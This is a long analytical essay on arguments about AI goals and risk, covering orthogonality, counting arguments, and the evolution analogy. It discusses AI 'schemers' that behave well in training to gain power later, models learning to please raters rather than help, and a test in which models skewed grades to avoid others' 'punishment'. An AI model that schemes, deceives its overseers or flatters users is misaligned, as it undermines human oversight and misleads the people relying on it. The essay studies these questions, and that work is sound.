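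Long tasks make this more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each step of a task has a 5 percent chance of going wrong in an unexpected way. A model that gives up at the first surprise will finish 77 percent of five-step tasks but only 8 percent of fifty-step tasks. A model that recovers from nine surprises out of ten will finish 98 percent of the short tasks and 78 percent of the long ones. So the longer the tasks, the more strongly reinforcement learning favours whatever in the weights makes a model persist. Developers also want this result. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, an otherwise unfriendly review of the book, says that every major AI lab is explicitly trying to build systems that can form goals and carry out long-term plans.

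The Changing Lanes reviewer thinks the book never shows that a persistent system has real preferences. On this view, the robotaxi finds a new route and a chess program defends its queen because their designs produce certain outputs from certain inputs. A system like that wouldn't care if somebody switched it off. According to the reviewer, the book would have to show why general problem-solving requires lasting goals that the system would protect from change, and its ten pages on the question don't show this.

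Part of this objection is mistaken, because human brains also produce outputs from inputs, and a mechanical explanation of how a system steers doesn't show that it isn't steering. But the reviewer is right that finishing a task is much more modest than having a goal that outlasts it. However persistently a robotaxi works to get its passenger to the airport, staying switched on overnight after the drop-off would do nothing for that task.

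Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines an "episode" as the period over which training directly pushes a model to do well. If an episode is a day's programming work, training rewards the model for what it achieves that day and doesn't directly push it to care about next year. The model might come to care about next year anyway, because nothing in its training taught it to care only about that day. Developers might also train for long-range goals on purpose, and Carlsmith expects them to have incentives to do so. Both routes are plausible, but competence alone doesn't guarantee either. The Argument's reviewer also pointed out that the book assumes long-term goals.

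The Changing Lanes reviewer has since come to agree somewhat more with the book. The review's new preface cites an Anthropic test in which models graded pieces of work. The models gave favourable grades about 74 percent of the time when a bad grade would get the work's author "punished", but only 3 percent of the time when a good grade would lead to the punishment. The reviewer calls this steering by anticipated consequences, and "not yet a goal".

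### Does the argument need a conscious machine?

A November 2025 essay in the online magazine The Hinternet objects to the behavioural definition. Its author thinks people who warn about AI have retreated from predicting that machines would develop malign intentions to insisting that it makes no difference whether machines have intentions. Yudkowsky and Soares raise the question of whether Stockfish really wants to win, but dismiss it: "That's between you and your dictionary." The essay's author replies that the answer affects what we should predict, and that much of Yudkowsky and Soares's case makes sense only if one presumes that the machines will wake up.

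The dictionary remark seems fair, at least for Stockfish. A player who leaves a queen undefended can predict that Stockfish will take it without deciding whether the program has an inner life. A pilot can likewise predict that a heat-seeking missile will follow the plane when it turns. If an AI reliably works around attempts to stop it, it will be equally hard to stop whether or not it feels determined.

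The objection would succeed if some behaviour that the argument depends on were impossible without consciousness. Perhaps only a conscious being could pursue its own project for years, but someone would have to show that, and the fact that Stockfish feels nothing doesn't show it. The objection does contain a useful warning about the word "wants". In ordinary English, a creature that wants things may also fear death and resent its captors, so a reader who has accepted "wants" in the thin sense can easily assume the rest without argument.

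### Why a good score doesn't settle the goal

If training does produce a system with goals in the behavioural sense, developers still don't set those goals directly. They score behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Another page on the book's website, about why an AI might pursue something it wasn't trained to pursue, describes an AI whose owner has trained it to paint a barn red. The AI might have come to prefer red barns, bright colours, smooth movements of its arm, or approving looks from its owner. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted. Yudkowsky and Soares think a mixture of many such drives is the most likely result.

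Training can even favour the wrong goal, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a developer grades a chatbot on 1,000 questions, each with a most helpful answer and a most pleasing answer. For 950 questions these are the same answer, and the raters approve of it. For the other 50, such as when a user asks for an opinion on a hopeless business plan, the two answers differ, and the raters prefer the pleasing one 40 times and the helpful one 10 times.

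| What the model aims at | Points where the answers coincide | Points where they differ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping the user | 950 | 10 | 960 |
| Pleasing the user | 950 | 40 | 990 |
| Getting the rater's approval, by either route | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The developer wanted a helpful model, and the raters preferred the helpful answer 96 percent of the time. But a model that aims to please the raters scores 30 points more than one that aims to help, so training pushes the weights toward pleasing them. Pleasing the raters is a proxy for helping, which means the two goals favor the same answers in most of the training but different answers elsewhere. A model that could guess what each rater would like, and supplied it, would score even higher.

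Better raters would change the result. If they picked the helpful answer in 45 of the 50 difficult cases, helping would beat pleasing by 995 points to 955. Aiming at approval would still score 1,000, because it matches the raters' mistakes as well as their good judgements. If the raters made no mistakes, helping and seeking approval would both score 1,000, so the scores would not show which of the two the model had learned. Which one it learned would depend on which was easier for gradient descent to reach from the pretrained weights.

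A developer who suspects that an AI has learned a particular proxy can write more questions on which that proxy fails and have experts grade the answers carefully. This works well for flattery, but less well if nobody has thought of the proxy, or if the graders can't tell a good answer from one that only looks good, such as a long program with a subtle security flaw. As Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, an AI that wants to help and an AI with odder drives both act helpfully in typical cases, so only unusual cases reveal the difference. A superintelligence would presumably meet many situations that no grader had seen.

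Collier doubts that the resulting goals would be as alien as the book suggests, because the most capable systems learn from text that people wrote, which is full of human values and ways of thinking. Their misbehaviour so far has also had ordinary explanations. For example, a chatbot flatters people because flattery keeps them using the product. The worked example fits this rather well, since pleasing people instead of helping them is a familiar human failing. It is still a goal the developer did not choose. But if unintended goals tend to resemble human ones, that affects how bad they are likely to be and makes it harder to treat an AI's goals as a random draw from everything a mind could want.

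### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. This contradicts many people's first response, which is that a truly intelligent machine would realise that flattery, or turning people into paper clips, was a poor goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and argues that nearly every point on it represents a possible agent. He allows a few exceptions. A system with very little intelligence might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

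Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding means to ends, and that skill can serve any end equally well. A route planner can direct a driver to a hospital or to a bank he intends to rob. Bostrom finds support in David Hume's view that a belief can't move anybody to act unless they also have some desire, though he adds that the thesis could hold even if Hume were wrong. He also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit thinks him irrational, but Bostrom's argument requires only that he could be an excellent planner, able to schedule all his painful dental work for Tuesdays.

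Bostrom presents the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible. In a footnote, he adds that it doesn't establish how easy it would be in practice to give a superintelligence a particular goal, including one that respects people. The thesis also doesn't imply that an AI's goals are unpredictable. If designers knew how to install a goal, we could predict that the system would pursue it, and a mind copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. The Effective Altruism Forum post *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* argues that writers on AI risk often defend the modest claim about possibility and then write as if they had shown that hostile goals were likely.

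This complaint seems right. Orthogonality is useful as a reason not to expect intelligence by itself to make a machine good, but it doesn't help estimate how often training would produce a bad goal. Even if every goal is possible, developers who could choose an AI's goals could still produce good ones consistently.

Language models have also weakened Bostrom's claim that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach, than one with human-like values. The claim was natural when people imagined programmers writing the goal in by hand. But nobody knows how to write either kind of goal into a language model's weights, and a decent imitation of human values is among the first things such a model learns from its training text. The imitation may not be the same as having those values, but an AI with the goal of counting grains of sand would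 currently be harder to make than one that imitates them.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon accept both the orthogonality thesis and the claim that superintelligent AI might escape human control. But they argue that the two can't be combined into one argument, because each is true only in a different sense of "intelligence". An AI that could outwit humanity would need general intelligence, meaning the whole range of human mental abilities and more. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. People can also question the end itself. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether that was a worthwhile way to spend a life, and give it up. A system that exceeded people at everything would presumably exceed them at this too.

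Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with a superintelligent Go player. People who believe in the danger readily imagine it working out that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or that it can't win if somebody turns it off. But they never seem to imagine it noticing that killing everybody would be bad, and Müller and Cannon ask why its thinking should stop short of that.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that a superintelligence could consider whether its goal was a good one, but would have to judge by the goal it already had. A paper clip maximiser that wondered whether to protect ecosystems instead would ask which choice led to more paper clips, and would usually keep its goal. Häggström describes an exception, in which a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paper clip it finds unless the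 maximiser converts to ecology, and offers a heap of paper clips the size of Sweden's highest mountain if it does. The maximiser then changes its goal because doing so leads to more paper clips.

The Go player could likewise consider the thought that killing everybody is bad. If "bad" meant "leads to fewer wins at Go", and the killing left the number of wins unchanged, the thought would be false. Greater intelligence would make the Go player less likely to believe it, just as, Häggström points out, it makes a system less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" meant "causes suffering", the Go player could agree that the killing was bad and still have no reason not to kill.

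Orthogonality might fail if there were moral facts that motivated anyone who understood them, a possibility Häggström leaves open. Bostrom thinks orthogonality could hold even then, because a system might be brilliant at planning but lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts fully. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such facts exist, so it would be rash to rely heavily on either answer.

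Häggström's reply is convincing for a system that judges everything by one clear final goal. He contrasts such a system with people, who often don't know their final goals and can be talked into new ones, and he suggests that this flexibility comes more from confusion than from wisdom. But a system that emerged from millions of small adjustments to its weights might be just as confused. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that it would have a jumble of drives, it might well revise its goals on reflection. Müller and Cannon would then be right that its goals could change, but they would still have given no reason to expect the change to favour people.

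### Counting the goals

Since orthogonality gives no probabilities, defenders often turn to a counting argument. They argue that hardly any of the goals an AI could have are the ones its developers intend, so training will probably produce one of the others. Carlsmith objects that the simplest form of this argument ignores that training doesn't pick goals at random. Most arrangements of car parts aren't a working car, but factories build cars without much difficulty because they don't arrange the parts at random.

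His own version therefore counts only the models that score well in training, and concerns what he calls "schemers", models that perform well in training in order to gain power later. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that isn't scheming will score well only if it values gold coins, something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself. A schemer can value almost anything, such as maximising paper clips, staples or happiness over all time, as long as it understands it is in training and expects good behaviour now to bring it power later. There are therefore more kinds of high-scoring schemer than of high-scoring non-schemer, so on this argument we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things being equal.

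Carlsmith doesn't fully trust this counting argument. If Bob's neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, it doesn't follow that Bob is having Chinese food tonight, because he may prefer Mexican. Training may similarly favour one class of model over another, however many members each class has. Carlsmith also shows how quickly selection can outweigh a difference in numbers. Suppose there were $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every goal of any other kind, and each step of gradient descent could halve the possibilities. Then 100 extra steps would cancel the advantage, and a large training run may take more than a million.

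That calculation is less reassuring than it looks, because steps of gradient descent can rule out schemers only if schemers do worse by some standard that training applies, and the argument began by assuming that they score well. Carlsmith thinks they would probably do a little worse, since a schemer has to spend effort working out how good behaviour serves its long-term plan and a straightforward model doesn't. He settles on what he calls the "hazy" counting argument, which is that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves significant weight without a specific reason to expect otherwise. He describes this argument as "unprincipled and informal". He put the overall probability that ordinary training methods would produce a schemer, given an AI capable of scheming, at about 25 percent.

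### The same count applied to arithmetic

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything. Their example is a network that researchers trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is

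$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000}$$

which has about 430 million digits. The training set contained 992 problems. Fixing the right answers to those 992 still leaves $19{,}999^{99{,}999{,}008}$ possibilities, and nearly all of them give nonsense for the remaining pairs. A count would predict that the network memorises its 992 answers and fails on everything else. In fact such networks do learn to answer problems they haven't seen.

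Gradient descent can reach a good network even when there are many bad ones nearby. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on new ones, and found many of them close to the good network that ordinary training produces. The bad networks got fewer than 53 percent of new cases right, where guessing would get 50 percent, while the good one got 98.5 percent.

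Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that one should treat all possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any. The rule gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on it) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The chance is 1/3 if one chooses the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one chooses a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one chooses the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. A "random" chord has no definite meaning until somebody specifies how to choose it, and the same is true of a "random"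 goal. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* still concludes that counting gives some evidence, though less the further the count is from how developers train these systems.

### Replies to the arithmetic objection

One reply in the discussion beneath Belrose and Pope's essay is that the count should give more weight to simple possibilities. A network that adds correctly follows a short rule, while one that adds the first 992 pairs correctly and then produces gibberish follows a very long one, so a weighted count correctly predicts that networks learn to add. Helpfulness has no such advantage, because a complete specification of what people want would be long and many unintended goals would be shorter. On this view, the weighted count works for both addition and AI goals, and only the unweighted count is absurd.

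Another reply is that tests reveal much less about a system's goals than about whether it can add. A network that has learned the wrong rule for addition will fail new problems, and its developers will see that it has failed. A capable schemer can give the right answer to any problem it recognises as a test, whatever it wants. This reply assumes that the system already understands its situation and plans ahead, and Belrose and Pope would ask how it acquired an unwanted long-term goal. A system that picked up good habits before it was capable of scheming might never start scheming.

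Another reply is that networks generalise well partly because researchers spent decades finding methods that made them do so and dropping the ones that didn't. When a method failed, they could find out and try another. Success at addition doesn't show whether developers would have the same chance with a superintelligence, which is a separate dispute.

The weighted version of the argument depends on facts about training, namely which goals it favours and by how much, and no longer gets much support from the enormous number of possible goals. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an AI pessimist and an optimist, the pessimist supposes that a survivable future requires specifying 100 "bits" of an AI's goals, which makes the target one part in $2^{100}$. The optimist asks whether the target is really so small or whether something roughly right would do, and neither has an established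 figure to settle the question.

Belrose and Pope's second objection is that an AI may not contain a goal in the required sense. They think many people picture a machine with one part that holds a goal and a separate part that works out how to achieve it, so that one could swap the goal and leave the rest alone. Training doesn't usually build networks that way, because it is wasteful to learn how to achieve every possible goal when the task requires only a few. They suggest instead that a network learns a large collection of habits triggered by different situations, and that people describe these habits as a goal if that sums them up neatly. They compare the pessimists to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who worried about whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. As long as the dots are nearly always flies, they think, the frog is aiming at the right thing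 in every sense that matters in practice.

This is a good corrective to talk of secret ambitions, and it fits the behavioural definition of wanting. But the frog does fine only where black dots are flies. If somebody rolls lead pellets past it, whether it eats them depends on whether it is after flies or black dots. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it is an open question which of a system's learned patterns would determine its behaviour in situations unlike its training. Those are the situations Yudkowsky and Soares worry about, so Belrose and Pope's estimate that scheming has a probability of "perhaps 0.1% or less" seems much too confident. The weakness of the counting argument is a reason to give up the near-certainty of scheming that some people draw from it, but it doesn't justify near-certainty that AIs won't scheme.

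A small experiment from the same discussion partly supports both sides. Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained a program to collect a coin in a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to go right, and when the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it. Putting the coin elsewhere in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem. An enormous number of strange rules would also have fitted the new training levels, but the program learned none of them. The researchers could fix the program's behavior because they already knew that reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand wall were different goals, and which one they wanted.

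## What did natural selection favour, and what do people want instead?

In the video game, running right led to the coin until the researchers moved it. Yudkowsky and Soares think something similar happened to people. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and their descendants want food, sex, affection and status, which used to lead to offspring more reliably than they do now. Some critics deny that selection favours any single thing, and others deny that people have strayed from what it favours.

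### Inclusive genetic fitness

Natural selection occurs when organisms inherit different traits and some of those traits help their bearers leave more copies of their genes. Inclusive genetic fitness is an organism's success in passing on copies of its genes, through its own offspring and through relatives. Counting only surviving offspring would miss the contribution of most worker honeybees, which leave none but feed and defend their mother's brood. That brood includes the sisters who will become queens, and those sisters carry many of the same genes.

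In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when a gene for helping relatives will spread. His rule is

$$rB > C$$

where $C$ is the number of offspring the helper gives up, $B$ is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result, and $r$ is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the relative inherited the same gene from a shared ancestor. For full siblings $r$ is 0.5, and for first cousins it is 0.125. Suppose a bird gives up one chick of her own so that her sister can raise three more. Then $rB$ is 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1, so selection favours helping. Helping a cousin on the same terms gives only 0.375, and selection works against it.

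This works because helping adds more copies of a rare helping gene than it loses, on average. Each of the helper's own chicks has a one-half chance of carrying the gene, so giving one up loses an average of half a copy. The sister also has a one-half chance of carrying it, so each of her chicks has a one-quarter chance, and three extra chicks add an average of three quarters of a copy.

Animals can follow the rule without understanding it. Jamieson Gorrell and colleagues reported in 2010 that red squirrels in the Yukon, which live alone on separate territories, had adopted five orphans in nearly two decades of observation. Each orphan was related to its adopter, and in every case the benefit to the orphan, multiplied by relatedness, outweighed the harm to the adopter's own litter. The researchers suspected that a squirrel notices when a neighbouring relative stops calling.

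### Organisms carry out adaptations

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who helped found evolutionary psychology, argued that organisms carry out adaptations rather than calculate fitness. An adaptation is a trait that selection built up because it helped ancestors reproduce, and it keeps operating whether or not it still helps. According to a comment beneath Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, biologists before the 1980s often modelled animals as if they were trying to maximise inclusive fitness. The models predicted foraging and mating quite well, but few biologists believed that anything in an animal's brain represented fitness.

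People also rely on indirect signs of kinship, since nobody can see a gene. In 2007 Debra Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides reported that adults were more willing to help a younger sibling, and more disgusted by the thought of sex with one, if they had seen their mother caring for that sibling as a baby. Among adults who had not seen this, the number of childhood years they had lived with the sibling predicted both reactions. Living together usually identifies siblings correctly, but it can be wrong. Unrelated children who grew up in the same group on an Israeli kibbutz seldom married each other.

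### Squirrels, sweeteners, beetles and peacocks

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the squirrel's hoarding to explain why selection tends to produce such shortcuts. To store nuts as part of a plan to have descendants, a squirrel would need to understand how winter, hunger and mating are connected. Its ancestors had to survive the winter long before any of them could have had a brain capable of this. A slight urge to bury nuts was a much smaller change than evolving that brain, and it worked immediately.

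The urge doesn't depend on understanding or even on experience. In the 1960s the zoologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised squirrels on liquid food in cages without soil. When he gave them nuts, they scratched at the bare floor, pushed the nuts down and made covering movements over them. Similarly, according to *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, beavers plug holes when they hear running water but ignore a visible leak that researchers have silenced.

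Sweet taste is a shortcut of the same kind, but people can understand what it is for. A gene that linked a receptor on the tongue to pleasure was more likely to arise than one that gave its bearer a concept of nutrition. Sucralose, the sweetener in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, is a sugar molecule in which chemists have replaced three groups of atoms with chlorine. It tastes about 600 times as sweet as sugar, and most of it passes through the body unused. People who put it in their coffee generally know this, and many choose it for that reason. The example shows that people want the sweetness itself, and will keep it while deliberately removing the energy that made a liking for it useful. It doesn't show that modern tastes reduce fitness, because sucralose may be good for people who already eat too much.

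In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia that mistook discarded beer bottles for females and tried to mate with them. Females of the species are big, brown and shiny, with a dimpled surface. The bottles were bigger, also brown and shiny, and had rows of small bumps near the base. When Gwynne and Rentz put four bottles on the ground, two of them attracted males within half an hour. The males stayed until somebody removed them, and one persisted while ants were biting him. The males relied on a cue that had worked for a very long time, but it failed once there were bottles that exaggerated it. A more intelligent beetle could tell a bottle from a female, but whether it then left the bottle would depend on what it wanted.

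In peacocks, the new pressure came from another animal's taste. The male's train is heavy and conspicuous, and it troubled Darwin until he proposed that peahens choose mates partly by their looks. Marion Petrie and colleagues found in 1991 that males with more eyespots on their trains mated more often, and a later experiment found that removing some of a male's eyespots reduced his mating success. Petrie also found that the chicks of more ornamented fathers survived better, so the preference may lead peahens to healthier mates. But Mariko Takahashi and colleagues watched a population in Japan for seven years and found no sign that females preferred elaborate trains. Biologists still disagree about what peahens like, even though they can watch the birds and alter their feathers.

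### Contraception and the birth rate

Defenders of the evolution analogy rely most on the example of contraception, because the people who use it understand what it prevents. Childlessness alone doesn't prove low inclusive fitness, since an aunt can pass on her genes through her nieces. But under Hamilton's rule, giving up two children would raise a woman's inclusive fitness only if it let her help her siblings raise more than four children they would not otherwise have had, and few childless people do this.

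World fertility was almost five children per woman in 1950, according to IntelliNews' *Which countries have fertility rates above the replacement level* (2026). The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts it at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. Replacement fertility, the rate at which each generation just replaces the one before, is about 2.1 where few children die and slightly higher for the world as a whole. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* (2026) reports an August 2026 paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who think the world probably fell below that rate this year.

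The world's population will still grow for decades, because so many people alive now have yet to have children. The United Nations expects it to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then decline slightly. It could fall faster after that. In UT Austin's *Making the Case for People*, the economist Dean Spears says that a world birth rate like that of the United States, about 1.6 children for every two adults, would be enough to shrink the population. At that rate, each generation would be four-fifths the size of the last, and the fifth generation would be about 40% the size of the first.

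The usual explanation is the demographic transition. As fewer children die, parents need fewer births to have the family they want. Children spend years at school instead of working on the farm, and pensions replace some of the support that grown children used to give. Women with more education and better-paid work give up more by staying at home. Modern contraception makes it easier to have a small family, but it can't be the main cause everywhere, because births in France began falling in the eighteenth century. The economist Lant Pritchett found in 1994 that differences in how many children women wanted accounted for about 90 percent of the differences in fertility between countries.

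Money explains only part of the recent decline. According to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, Singapore has committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in its 2026 financial year, but its fertility rate fell from 1.24 a decade ago to 0.87 in 2025. Larger payments might do more, but Singaporeans are already far richer than their great-grandparents, who had much larger families.

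In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala objects that contraception changed less than proponents of the argument suppose. People have always been able to limit the size of their families, if only by infanticide or neglect. He quotes anthropologists who recorded that 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo foragers of Bolivia ended in infanticide. Foragers have to carry small children from camp to camp, so they want fewer than farmers, who can put children to work. Sotala thinks evolution gave people a mechanism for weighing children against other things they care about, and that this mechanism still works as it always did.

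Sex was never enough to produce descendants, since somebody had to want to keep the baby alive. Fewer births can sometimes mean more surviving children. Nicholas Blurton Jones estimated in the 1980s that !Kung women in southern Africa, who carried both infants and food over long distances, would raise the most survivors by leaving about four years between births, which is roughly what they did. Small modern families don't seem to lead to more descendants in this way. Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson (2012) followed about 14,000 people born in Uppsala between 1915 and 1929, along with their descendants up to 2009. Smaller families produced richer and better-educated descendants, but fewer of them. So even if people still weigh children against other things as their ancestors did, the result is now different.

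### Could anyone have predicted these tastes?

Yudkowsky asks in *Thou Art Godshatter* why selection didn't produce minds that care only about inclusive genetic fitness. Such beings would eat because they had reasoned that they needed food to reproduce, and would lose interest in sweets as soon as sweets became harmful. He answers that a mind able to reason about its genetic fitness is very hard to build. Most of our ancestors had no concept of a gene, and nobody can see within their lifetime how many descendants a decision will lead to, whereas simple likes and dislikes gave results at once.

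Lacking the concept of fitness can't fully explain why people don't pursue it, because they have understood grandchildren for as long as they have had language. Wanting as many grandchildren as possible would have been a fair substitute for wanting fitness, but hardly anyone lives that way. Jacob Cannell, a critic of the analogy, argues in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* that a brain running on about 20 watts couldn't maximise fitness by explicit calculation. In his view, a large set of partly independent drives is the efficient design, and a creature that reasoned everything out from first principles would have done worse. If he is right, the mixture of human desires worked well in the conditions where it evolved, but that doesn't make it any more dependable in new ones.

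Someone who knew only the selection pressure would have struggled to predict the resulting drives. Animals all need energy from food, but their tastes differ. Cats have a broken copy of a gene for the sweet receptor and show little interest in sugar. Hummingbirds descend from birds that lost the same receptor, but they live on nectar and detect its sugar with a modified version of the receptor that other animals use for savoury tastes. Aspartame, which tastes sweet to people, doesn't attract them. Yudkowsky uses ice cream as an example. An observer who knew that early humans needed fat, sugar and salt might guess that their descendants' favourite treat would be bear fat with honey and salt, but would have no reason to expect from those needs that people would want it frozen.

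The same observer would still have been right about a lot. People like rich food and want sex, and most love their children. Selection pressure is a rough guide to what people care about, but a poor one to what they will choose once they can manufacture almost anything. An observer who could also study people, and see what they ate when they had a choice, would make better predictions than one who reasoned from selection pressure alone.

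### Is fitness a goal at all?

Sotala's main argument is that the evolution analogy misdescribes selection from the start. Imagine moths that each lay 300 eggs in a sooty town. If 1 percent of the light moths' offspring survive to breed and 1.33 percent of the dark moths' do, the two kinds have fitnesses of 3 and 4. Ignoring the complications of sexual inheritance, the ratio of dark moths to light ones grows by a factor of 4/3 in each generation. If they start in equal numbers, then after seven generations the ratio is

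$$\left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^7 \approx 7.5$$

and about 88 percent of the moths are dark. When the air clears, light moths do better and the change goes into reverse.

Sotala would say that selection favoured dark colour and then light colour, and that the figures 3 and 4 only measure how strongly it did so. Anything that selection favours has high fitness by definition. If a moth collector had done the culling, people would say he was selecting for colour, and "selecting for fitness" would sound odd. The paper *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports part of this view. It compares four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that under each one, fitness measures the intensity of selection. Biologists can therefore state the basic theory of evolution without using the word "fitness".

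Sotala infers that we should expect people to pursue the particular things selection favoured, such as caring for their children, and observes that most people do. An AI whose developers consistently rewarded one thing might then be more reliable than people, whom selection shaped to want many competing things.

One commenter on Sotala's post replies that the moths' colours weren't arbitrary. Each colour became common when moths of that colour survived and reproduced, so survival and reproduction are the common factor behind both changes. The commenter also doubts that this point matters much. The analogy requires only that a drive spread because it used to have some result, and that the drive persisted after it stopped having that result. Sotala accepts this much, but objects to the stronger claim that people now behave in ways wholly disconnected from what selection favoured, and to the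 inference that an AI's behaviour would become equally unrecognisable.

His hope for an AI trained on one thing also depends on developers being able to reward only that thing. Selection couldn't favour a parent's concern for children without also favouring whatever feelings and habits accompanied it. Developers have the same difficulty when they reward helpfulness, as with the chatbot that learned to please its raters.

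Other critics say that evolution has no goals, so nothing can be misaligned with it. They are right if misalignment requires a developer with intentions, since evolution had none. Soares agrees that evolution can't want anything. TekhneMakre, a pseudonymous critic of Cannell, conceded the point in their dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, and proposed the term "selection-misaligned" for cases where a process selects strongly for one result but produces an agent that plans and acts to bring about another. This definition doesn't require the process to have intentions, and it fits people who use contraception.

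If the defenders stop talking about evolution's goals, they can no longer warn engineers that evolution tried to make creatures that cared about fitness, and failed. It is more accurate to say that selection spread some drives that no longer have the effects that made them spread, but that doesn't describe anyone trying and failing to choose a mind's goals.

### Are eight billion people a success?

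Cannell thinks the analogy supports the opposite conclusion. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he proposes judging the outcome by the number of copies of human genes. By that standard, humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. He adds that if intelligence usually made a species lose interest in reproducing, we might expect to find ruins left by clever dinosaurs or elephants that built civilisations and then died out, but none have been found. He admits that a species that died out this way wouldn't be around to ask the question. The absence of ruins also fits the simpler explanation that no other species ever became clever enough to build a city.

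TekhneMakre replies that selection within a species favours genes that become more common relative to other genes, whatever happens to total numbers. Suppose a gene makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than their neighbours but slightly reduces everybody's reproduction. It will spread through the whole species, even if the species shrinks or dies out. Sotala's post gives a similar textbook example. A bush that grows a trunk shades its neighbours and takes their water. Its descendants take over, but once every plant has a trunk, they all shade one another and use energy for wood instead of fruit, so the trees leave fewer offspring than the bushes did.

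Cannell answers that selection also operates between groups and species, and that this counteracts such genes. This sometimes happens, but most biologists think selection within species is usually much stronger. He also says his argument doesn't depend on the exact measure, because people score well on any reasonable one.

Cannell is right about the numbers, but they don't show that people were trying to increase them. The modern population boom happened mainly because death rates fell, as people used better food, clean water and medicine to keep themselves and their children alive. Almost any goal would have given them reason to do that. TekhneMakre therefore suggests looking at what people do when survival no longer constrains them, and asking how many more copies of their genes they could have left if they had tried. People in rich countries could have left many more.

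Cannell calls it circular to count a future population collapse as evidence, since it hasn't happened. That was a fair reply in 2023, but the probable fall in fertility below replacement in 2026 is evidence from the present, although it isn't a collapse. One commenter points out that high-fertility groups will make up more of each new generation, and that selection will spread a strong wish for children if it is partly heritable. That would take many generations, while customs and technology can change within one.

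Cannell's estimate is less optimistic than his title. He imagines a single medieval person using magic to take over the world and remake it to suit himself, and gives a 50 to 90 percent chance that the result would still score reasonably well on fitness. In the discussion of *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a reader asked whether a lone superintelligence that cared about human welfare as much as a randomly chosen person cares about maximising descendants would count as a success. Cannell said no. His optimism depends on there being many AIs, whose different departures from human interests would partly cancel out, much as a species can thrive even though many of its members leave no descendants.

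### People who want children

The simplest objection to the analogy is that many people want children and work hard to have them. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which only 22 percent of those polled neither had children nor wanted any. Cannell points to aristocrats' historical concern with bloodlines, and to men who donate sperm without payment or even break the law to father more children.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in *A lot of people want kids*, that wanting children is different from wanting to spread one's genes. Sperm banks pay their donors, but a man who cared above all about his genes would pay the bank and compete for a place there as fiercely as people compete for a place at Harvard. Most tyrants in history had the power to father thousands of children but didn't try. The reply seems strong, because donating sperm is far easier than bringing up a child and can give a man many more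 descendants. A few men do behave as a fitness maximiser would, and other people find them alarming.

They also imagine a treatment that replaces the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, preventing all disease without changing the child's personality. They expect most parents would be delighted, which would suggest that parents never cared about genes. This thought experiment is less decisive than the sperm bank example because it depends on what counts as a gene. If the new machinery carried the same heritable information and passed it on, one could call that a success for the genes in a new material. A commenter on Cannell's post makes the related point that history so far fits both the view that selection favoured copies of DNA and the view that it favoured copies of the same information in any form. The two views make different predictions only about cases that haven't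 come up yet.

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares poses a harsher test by imagining an offer to kill you and use your atoms to build a machine that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. A true fitness maximiser would accept, and nearly everyone else would be horrified. Soares separates the claim that humans don't maximise fitness from the more controversial claim that the future would be bad if it were run by an AI that cared about human values only as much as people care about fitness. People's horror easily supports the first claim, but the second depends on how far the AI's other wants would lead it away from what people value, and on how much power it had.

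### How far the biology goes

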